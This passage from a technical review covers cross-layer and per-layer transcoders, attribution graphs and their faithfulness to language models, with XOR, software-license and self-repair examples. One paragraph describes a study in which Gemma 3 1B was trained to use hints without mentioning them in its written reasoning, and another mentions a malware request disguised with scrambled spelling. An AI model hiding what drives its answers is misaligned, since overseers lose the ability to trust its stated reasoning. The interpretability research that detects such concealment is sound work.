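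Over a larger set of prompts, switching from PLTs to CLTs also improved the scores more than any other change of method. The gap in replacement score may come largely from path length. If 78% of the input at each step comes from tokens or features, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 of its influence free of errors. At 80% per step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.60. These results are close to the observed scores, but this is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt. A CLT can therefore get a much higher replacement score without explaining any single step much better.

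For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the CLT graph has shorter paths than the PLT graph. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven in which every feature represents Copenhagen and activates the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 write directly to all later layers, which replaces the whole chain. Ameisen and colleagues think such chains exist because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models. Normalization would then shrink older information relative to newer information, so the network would have to keep strengthening any information that later layers use.

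Collapsing the chain makes the graph easier to read and lets us trace it back to the input even if one feature is missing, but it also removes detail. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on the two kinds of feature reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works the way the PLT graph shows, the CLT reaches the right answer by a different route, a problem that the next section examines.

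In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode published a comparison on GPT-2 of CLTs and PLTs with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs again generally had higher replacement scores, but the gap was smaller and PLTs were not dramatically worse. The report also shows that the score can fall while another measure improves. Further training brought one replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's, reducing the divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

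The replacement score also depends on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that divides a fixed number of active features among the layers depending on the token. With 360 active features per token, it scored 0.04 higher than a version with a fixed number at each layer. A JumpReLU version came second despite having the worst reconstruction error. This was because it had 452 active features, which created more paths through which influence could flow in the graph.

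### Testing the graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs beyond individual case studies, which can confirm only a few chosen effects. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

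This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence one another most. It is weaker evidence that they get the size of the effects right, because a rank correlation compares only their order. The ablations also kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not measure effects that depend on attention changing.

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how their activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Over the following layers, the direction of the replacement model's response became gradually less accurate, while the error in its size grew much faster, especially with larger CLTs. They suspect that these errors arise partly because the replacement model freezes the normalization factors,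 which change with the activations in the original model. PLTs had similar cosine similarities, but their errors grew slightly faster.

The successful case studies are easier to reconcile with these results because their tests were coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features by large amounts, chose the range of layers with the strongest effect, and checked mainly whether other groups became more or less active.

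Some graphs explain very little. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

### What frozen attention hides

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output. It leaves out the most interesting step, which is why attention heads picked out that word, because it takes attention patterns as given, like the path sums for attention-only models. The heads are presumably induction heads.

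The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku answers B to a question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in this step. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens multiplies the residual stream of one by a matrix W and by the stream of the other. If both streams are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

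score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢ · W uⱼ)

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the strengths of features i and j at the attending and attended tokens, and uᵢ and uⱼ are their directions. The formula omits terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to find out which scores need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads first carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in these heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to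 another option changed the model's choice.

To explain attention patterns in terms of features, Kamath and colleagues had to replace CLTs with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Between two distant transcoder features, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. With an SAE at every layer, each edge crosses only one layer, but edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand. The attention scores also don't fully explain an attention pattern, because the softmax depends on all the scores together, and a token can receive high attention because the others score low.

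Another approach replaces the attention blocks as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention, and combines it with transcoders to trace induction in a two-layer model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) that by April 2026 the OpenMOSS team had extended this approach to Qwen3-1.7B and anyone could generate attribution graphs of this kind on the website Neuronpedia.

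Further training can also simplify a model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that leaves GPT-2 with far fewer active attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attention behind an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. However, these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

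### Open tools and released CLTs

At first, few researchers outside large companies could train CLTs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. This CLT has 65,536 features at each of 16 layers. The number of decoder vectors per feature falls from 16 at the first layer to one at the last, giving the CLT about 18 billion decoder weights, many times more than the model it describes. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, although scores for different models and prompts are not directly comparable.

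Researchers can also use CLTs that others have trained. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses a public CLT for Gemma-2-2B with about 2.5 million features. Graphs built with this CLT contain 600 to 5,000 features even for short factual prompts, and an experienced researcher may need about two hours to read one. Birardi and Paulo group the features automatically by checking which words activate them across several related prompts.

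To test the groups, the researchers tried to change the model's answer to questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by suppressing the groups for one state and strengthening those for another. The model switched to the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The success rate was only 18.9% for questions about painters. The researchers did not freeze attention, which makes the successes more convincing, but they searched for the combination of groups and the strength that worked best for each pair.

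Attribution graphs can also explain targets other than output tokens. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features that appeared only in the graph for a toxicity probe reduced the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted tokens. Ablating features that appeared only in the graph for the next token changed every prediction but barely affected the probe's score. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features also changed 25% of the predictions.

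Released CLTs can also show where further training has changed a model. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. They then applied CLTs trained on the original model to the retrained one. Reconstruction got worse mainly at layers 20 to 23, which suggests that the new computation is there. But the hint-specific part of this change was about a tenth of the total, and the CLTs could not separate it from harmless changes in format.

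### Image and protein models

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CLTs could replace the MLP blocks in later layers with little loss of accuracy. They could also replace all the blocks for one token that collects information about the whole image. This token's MLP outputs drew on features from many earlier layers. For tokens that represent image patches, each layer's output came mostly from features at the same layer, so a CLT works much like a set of PLTs for these tokens.

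Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) compared CLTs and PLTs more directly in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, using a six-layer version of ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences. They replaced its MLP blocks but kept the original attention outputs, because errors built up badly when they recomputed those too. A classifier for protein families had an average F1 score of 0.92 with the original model, 0.82 with the CLT and 0.50 with PLTs. The gap between the CLT and PLTs was much smaller for predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, with rank correlations of 0.50 for the original model, 0.41 for the CLT and 0.38 for PLTs.

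Small circuits within the CLT, averaging 150 features or about 0.8% of the total, were enough for an F1 score of 0.73 on protein families. Some of these features matched known biology, such as a short sequence common to many protein kinases. The PLTs had the same training settings and number of active features as the CLT but fewer decoder weights, so part of the CLT's advantage may come from its size.

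## When a cross-layer transcoder skips the model's own steps

A replacement model can give the same outputs as the original network but compute them through different steps. Similarly, two programs can both sort a list correctly even if one repeatedly swaps neighboring items and the other sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original network only to the extent that the two work the same way, which is called faithfulness.

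The question matters more for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that an SAE only describes what an activation vector contains. Its features may make a computation hard to follow, but they won't misrepresent it. A transcoder is supposed to show how an MLP block computes its output, and it can get this wrong even if its predictions are accurate and every feature has a clear meaning.

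### A transcoder that memorizes a repeated example

Olah demonstrates this with a single layer that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each entry has two units of its own, and no unit uses more than one entry. In the training data, an entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learns almost exactly the layer's own units.

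Olah then repeats one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it makes up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an additional feature that recognizes p and writes p to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The ordinary features for the first three entries also change, so that they stay off when the input is p. The original layer has no special unit for p and treats it like any other input. The transcoder memorizes p because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorization depended on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

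Language models probably memorize some of their training text, and a feature like this would be correct in those cases. We can't tell from the reconstruction error whether this is such a case, because the error can be low either way.

Small changes to the input do reveal the difference. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. For p, the feature's sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder's first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which match the original layer's. If the first entry falls to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1). But the feature's activation also falls to 0.9, and if no other feature switches on, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

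### Matching local derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input. For the first three entries at p, the original layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 in the example. Computing full Jacobians would take too much computation for a large model, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives an estimate of the penalty with little computation. When Olah added this penalty, the memorized feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the first three entries were still slightly off.

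Training could find ways around the penalty. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on total activation, but it can still greatly change the Jacobian. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable when the original network uses superposition. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain small effects from those other things, which a good explanation should leave out.

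Researchers have also used Jacobians to measure how faithful per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are in language models. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLP blocks in Anthropic's 18-layer research model, and the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders got larger. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of this came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the original block, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05.

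These low values partly reflect sparsity. If 100 features are active, the transcoder's Jacobian has a rank of at most 100, so it can respond to changes in at most 100 independent directions. If the original block responded equally strongly in 1,000 directions, the transcoder's cosine similarity could be at most √(100/1,000), or about 0.32. Real blocks don't respond equally in every direction, so the limit will usually be higher, but a value well below 1 doesn't by itself show that the features are wrong.

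*Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing transcoders on a model whose true MLP computation is known by construction. The transcoder had a normalized reconstruction error of only 0.01, but the directions it wrote to had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. Transcoders recovered the computation better than SAEs, but far less accurately than their reconstruction error would suggest.

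A per-layer transcoder (PLT) can differ from the original model only to a limited extent, because it must predict each block's output from that block's actual input in a single step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) must also reconstruct every block's output, but it can differ more because it can use features that read the residual stream many layers earlier.

### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

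Georg Lange, Rick Goldstein and colleagues show what can go wrong in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

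f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If b is true and a is false, f is 1. Otherwise both are 0. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one unit, which is 1 only if both XORs are true:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The residual stream has a separate dimension for each of these nine values, so we know exactly what the network computes and where.

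Lange and colleagues trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the activations perfectly. The second-layer PLT read only e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the whole expression was true, like the original unit. The CLT had about two active features per input at the first layer and none at the second. Its first-layer features wrote the value of i directly.

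Eight of the CLT's first-layer features were in use, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs that make the expression true. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. It is easy to write down a feature of the first kind. For example,

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Adding up four such features gives i in one step, without e, f, g or h.

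In this network, the second layer needs the first layer's results. When Lange and colleagues blocked the connection between the two layers, the network could no longer compute the expression. A single feature that writes to both layers is therefore not justified here, as it would be in cross-layer superposition, where several layers jointly compute one feature. Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that requiring a CLT to reconstruct every layer, not just the final output, would keep its mechanisms close to the original model's. In this network, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly but still left out a step.

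### Why extra decoders are cheap

Lange and colleagues argue that the usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Some features must be active at the first layer anyway, to reconstruct that layer's output. Letting an already active feature write to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature at a later layer adds more.

The penalty uses the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors. For N vectors of length 1, this is

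√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

A feature that writes equally to 16 layers therefore has a decoder length of 4, while 16 separate features would have a total length of 16. The tanh function makes the difference in penalty even larger for strongly active features. CLTs that use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, don't penalize decoder length, so extra decoders incur no penalty.

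The penalty applies only to active features, so it may not discourage the transcoder from replacing a deep computation with a shallow one. The shallow replacement usually needs many more features, but a large lookup table can incur little penalty as long as each input uses only a few of its entries.

This argument doesn't fully explain the XOR result. On average over the 16 inputs, 1.25 of the network's own five units are on, while the CLT used about two features. A description that followed the network's steps might therefore have been sparser than the one the CLT learned. The comparison is approximate because Lange and colleagues rescaled the activations before training.

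### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If CLTs favor early features because extra decoders add little to the sparsity penalty, they should have more active features at early layers than at late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. They also trained PLTs on the summed loss of all layers, which allowed an uneven distribution of active features, but the PLTs still had similar numbers of active features across layers.

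Results for Qwen3-8B support this only in part. The transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* averaged 10 active features per layer across the model's 36 layers, with the most, 14.4, at layer 16. Layers around the middle are the hardest to reconstruct, and a JumpReLU CLT for the same model also had the most active features at layer 16. But layer 3 had 13.8 active features even though it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. The paper attributes both figures to the fact that an early feature can write to many later layers while counting as active only once.

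An uneven distribution doesn't prove that a CLT skips steps. If several layers merely repeat a feature, as in the chain of Copenhagen features, a CLT can represent it once at an early layer and use fewer features later. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature persisting through ten layers can look the same as a shortcut past them.

They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT and Google DeepMind's public PLTs. The prompts included memorized texts, sentences written for the test and sentences from the internet. (The number of prompts is 60 in the text and 45 in a figure caption.) For each layer, they calculated what share of the positive contributions to the most likely next token came from features in that layer or earlier ones. With PLTs, this share grew roughly evenly from layer to layer. With the CLT, nearly all of the positive contributions came from features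 in the first two layers.

This difference is large, but the two sets of transcoders came from different groups and were not otherwise matched. The measure also assigns a contribution to the layer where a feature reads, even if the feature writes to the output from a much later layer, so we would expect some shift toward early layers even in a faithful CLT.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined the features in public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer where it read, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The paper tentatively concludes that connections across layers are unfaithful to the original model. But cross-layer superposition would produce a similar pattern, because a feature that several layers compute together need not resemble any single neuron.

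Transcoders can also describe a task as a table of special cases when the model uses a general method. Lindsey and colleagues give addition as an example in their August 2025 comparison of CLTs and PLTs. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show features for particular combinations of digits, like those in the previous section. These features may give the right answers without showing the structure that lets the model add numbers in general.

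Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found something similar with a CLT for GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number greater than 11. One feature was active only for years ending in a number close to 11, and it favored larger numbers over smaller ones. Another favored even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The resulting circuit differed somewhat from the one earlier researchers had found by patching the model's own components.

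But CLTs don't skip every intermediate step. In the state capitals experiment in the previous section, a public CLT for Gemma-2-2B had features for the intermediate state, and changing them often changed the model's answer. A direct route also isn't necessarily an error, because a model may use both direct and indirect routes. For the same task, Lindsey and colleagues report a graph for Gemma-2-2B in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which then activate features for Austin, alongside shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin.

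### Two accounts of a software license

Lange and colleagues' most detailed example is the MIT License, a standard software license that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes words related to selling, such as "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they make "sell" almost certain. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for the memorized text.

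The CLT graph also has features that promote forms of "sell", but their input comes mainly from features in the first two layers. Those early features identify individual tokens or are almost always active. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features in this graph. Judging by the CLT graph, the model simply looks up the memorized text.

To check whether the present-tense features were real, the researchers tested them on 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the new prompts and in none of the controls. Reversing the features at moderate strength made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a license the researchers had made up, it similarly made the model switch to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

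These experiments are good evidence that the model distinguishes "sell" from "selling" in a way that isn't specific to this license, and that the CLT graph leaves this out. They don't show that the PLT graph is right about everything else. Reversing a feature shows that its direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally computes its answer through the steps in the graph. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the intermediate steps would be artifacts of the PLTs.

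A reader suggested another explanation, that this particular CLT just happened to miss a feature. The authors replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions likely, but agreed that they needed more examples. They added that CLTs do poorly on memorized sequences, for reasons they could not yet explain, so a memorized license may not be a typical test.

### What counts as faithful

The XOR network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually practical. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems may force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps. For example, a network needs only 21 units in two layers to check whether ten XORs are all true, while a table with one feature for each input that makes the expression true would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, features. Shortcuts should therefore be most common where a few cases cover most of the training data.

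Another reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and so asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original network gave different outputs. The reply was that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two models could give the correct product for every pair of numbers, so that no input would distinguish them, even though one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school.

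The table compares the value of i in the original XOR network with its value in a lookup table made of four features like the one above. The trained CLT's weights could give different results on inputs other than 1 and −1.

| Test | Original network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0.9, −1, 1, −1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input (1.25, −1.25, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1), with e set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

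The two give the same value of i for every input whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, so testing new inputs in that range would never reveal the difference. Ablating e by setting it to 0 does reveal it, because the original network needs e and the lookup table doesn't use it. A faithful explanation should therefore predict the effects of interventions as well as the outputs for new inputs. This matters if, for example, someone wants to change a model's behavior by editing an intermediate step.

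### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues recommend testing the connection between layers whenever a CLT graph shows one feature writing to several of them. If the layers compute the feature independently, blocking the later layer's access to the earlier layer's result should leave the behavior intact. If the behavior breaks, the graph has probably merged two steps into one. The test is easy in the XOR network, where every value has its own dimension, but much harder in a language model, where many features share the same dimensions.

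Their preferred change to training is to penalize the sum of a feature's decoder lengths, as the original crosscoder loss does, instead of the length of the joined vector. Writing to 16 layers would then count as 16, not 4. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The reader also found that decoder lengths varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh function harder to set.

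The tanh function may explain why so little changed. The table gives the penalty for one feature that writes to 16 layers and for 16 separate features, where s is the value inside tanh for a feature that writes to a single layer.

| Penalty | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, joined decoder length: tanh(4s) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| One feature, summed decoder lengths: tanh(16s) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
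| Sixteen separate features: 16 tanh(s) | 1.59 | 12.19 |

Summing the decoder lengths raises the penalty for weakly active features, but the penalty for strongly active ones is already at its maximum. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder separately and then adding the results would entirely remove the advantage that the penalty gives to features spanning several layers.

Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts, and training would require much less compute. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers, and limiting each feature to five layers would reduce this to 390. But shortcuts within those five layers would still be possible. The two layers of the XOR network are adjacent, so even a limit of two layers would allow the lookup table.

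Lange and colleagues also suggest penalizing uneven numbers of active features across layers, though this could force a CLT to learn spurious features at layers that do very little. Training could instead reward features whose activations follow those of the network's neurons. That would tie the CLT more closely to the network, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

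Jacobian matching would detect the shortcut in the XOR network. When the expression is true, the original second layer's output changes with e, f, g and h, but the CLT has no active features that read them at that layer. But matching each layer's Jacobian separately would also penalize features that correctly represent the joint work of several layers, because those features read only at the first of these layers.

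Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose replacing transcoder features with units that each have their own matrix. The input determines whether a unit switches on, and an active unit multiplies the whole input vector by its matrix. A single active unit can therefore respond to changes in many directions, which a transcoder feature cannot. In the 18-layer model, these units matched the original Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. However, they cover only one layer at a time, and a matrix is often harder to interpret than a feature's single output direction.

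## Whether multi-layer units add up

The effect of changing several units at once is much easier to predict if it is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. For 100 units, the prediction would then require only 100 individual effects. If the units interact, it may also require the effect of changing every pair, and possibly larger groups.

### Directions among activation codes

The question came up in 2022, when a reader of the polytope work asked how activation codes could help with pictures that have several properties, such as a duck on a sunny day. Clustering can't separate the duck from the sunshine, so Sharkey suggested looking instead for directions among the codes. He described these as roughly "directions in pathway-space", because codes for several layers record routes through the network.

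To find such directions, one would treat each code as a vector with a 1 or 0 for each unit. A direction then assigns a number to every unit. For instance, a "sunny" direction might be the average code of sunny pictures minus the average code of all other pictures. Several directions could be present in one picture, just as several features of a sparse autoencoder can be.

Sharkey thought that if the directions shared no neurons, one could understand how a network divides up its work by simply adding the directions. But he strongly expected them to share neurons, in which case addition would not always work, and he did not yet know how to solve this problem.

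Having no neurons in common would not quite be enough for directions to add up, because the gates along a path multiply. In the path sum for the small two-input network, the path x₁ → h₁ → k₁ → y contributes 4 at the input (2, 1) if h₁ and k₁ are both on, and nothing if either is off. A direction that contains only h₁ and another that contains only k₁ share no neuron, but neither alone makes this path contribute. Adding directions could also produce codes that no input has, since only nine of the small network's 16 conceivable codes occur.

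### Measuring an interaction

To test whether two units add, one can run the network four times, with both units present, with each one alone and with neither:

interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

Here f is the output. This is the interaction from the earlier ablation table with its sign reversed, because it starts with neither unit present and adds them. An AND relation gives +1 and an OR relation gives −1.

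The table applies this to h₁ and h₂ in the small network at (2, 1). Removing a unit means setting its output to zero. In the last column, all the gates stay as they were at (2, 1), so the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 3 in every row.

| Units present | k₁ | k₂ | y = 2k₁ + k₂ | y with frozen gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only h₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Only h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
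| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The real network has an interaction of 4 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the effects of h₁ and h₂ don't add. The interactions at k₁ and k₂ have opposite signs. If the output were k₁ + k₂, they would cancel, and a test of the output alone would miss both interactions.

The interaction is zero with frozen gates because the function is then affine, and effects add in every affine function, whatever its weights. This result is therefore not evidence that effects add in the original model, where the gates can change. The same limit applies to the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which freeze attention patterns and normalization factors.

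Scores can also add up when the units' effects do not. The Shapley values of h₁ and h₂ are 3.5 and 0.5, which sum to the full change of 4, because the method divides the interaction equally between the two units.

In a ReLU network, the effects of two input changes add up if all the inputs involved share an activation code. Suppose we raise x₁ from 2 to 3 and x₂ from 1 to 1.5, separately and together. The output is 4 with neither change, 7 with the first, 4.5 with the second and 7.5 with both. The interaction is 7.5 − 7 − 4.5 + 4 = 0, because all four inputs lie in the polytope with code 1111. Setting a unit to zero is a much larger change and often crosses a polytope boundary.

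### Adding up evidence for a fact

The best-known evidence for addition in language models comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions:

- Several components each directly raise the score of the correct answer.
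- The components differ in which other answers they raise.
- Together they favor the correct answer, even if some of them would choose another answer alone.

To measure direct contributions, they multiplied what each component writes to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the output scores. They also split each attention head's contribution between the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of").

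Some heads, called subject heads, get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They raise the scores of answers connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise the scores of many countries. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLP blocks also raise the scores of many countries, without favoring the correct one. All of these sources raise the score of "Italy", so it ends up ahead of both "Rome" and "Spain".

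Some components seem to work independently. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball", even though the prompt asks for a country. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the most important relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject. But information about the subject seems to reach the relation tokens before mixed heads read them, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

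The contributions would sum to the output score in any transformer once the normalization factor is fixed. Chughtai and colleagues found that several different components support the same answer, but they did not test whether the effects of removing two of these components add. They also wrote their small dataset by hand and kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

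Their toy example shows that whether units add up also depends on which output is measured. In it, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The score is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 and 9, and −1.5 for 5, so the interaction between the circuits in the score is 0.5 − (−0.5) − (−0.5) + (−1.5) = 0. But the model answers "true" only when both circuits contribute, so they have an AND relation in their effect on the answer.

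Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to add evidence from several shallow circuits because this takes fewer steps than using one deep circuit. A little support for wrong answers does little harm as long as the correct answer's total is clearly higher.

### Self-repair after ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a component usually lowers the answer's score by less than the component had contributed directly. If every component's contribution were independent, the score should fall by at least that amount. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, and ablated each attention and MLP block by replacing its output with its output from other prompts.

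Later blocks made up for part of the loss. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention block at layer 18, the attention block at layer 20 contributed much more. Later MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less when an attention block no longer raised it. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Suppose a main block adds 1 to a score, and a backup block adds 0.7 only when the main block is missing. The score is 1 with both blocks, 1 with the main block alone, 0.7 with the backup alone and 0 with neither. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7, which is close to an OR relation.

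The effects of units within the ablated layer might still add up, because McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated roughly in proportion to the ablated layer's direct contribution. At layer 23 of 32, the direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. If later layers restored 70% of whatever was removed, ablating two units that contribute 1 and 2 would lower the score by 0.3 and 0.6 separately, and by 0.9 together. Testing this would require ablating units in pairs, but McGrath and colleagues ablated one block at a time.

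This version of Chinchilla repairs itself even though it was trained without dropout, an earlier explanation for self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components even without dropout.

Self-repair could be a response to unnatural activations and so tell us little about normal use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect without ablating anything. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs. If two such vectors have the same length, a value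 of −0.2 means the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

The pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit.

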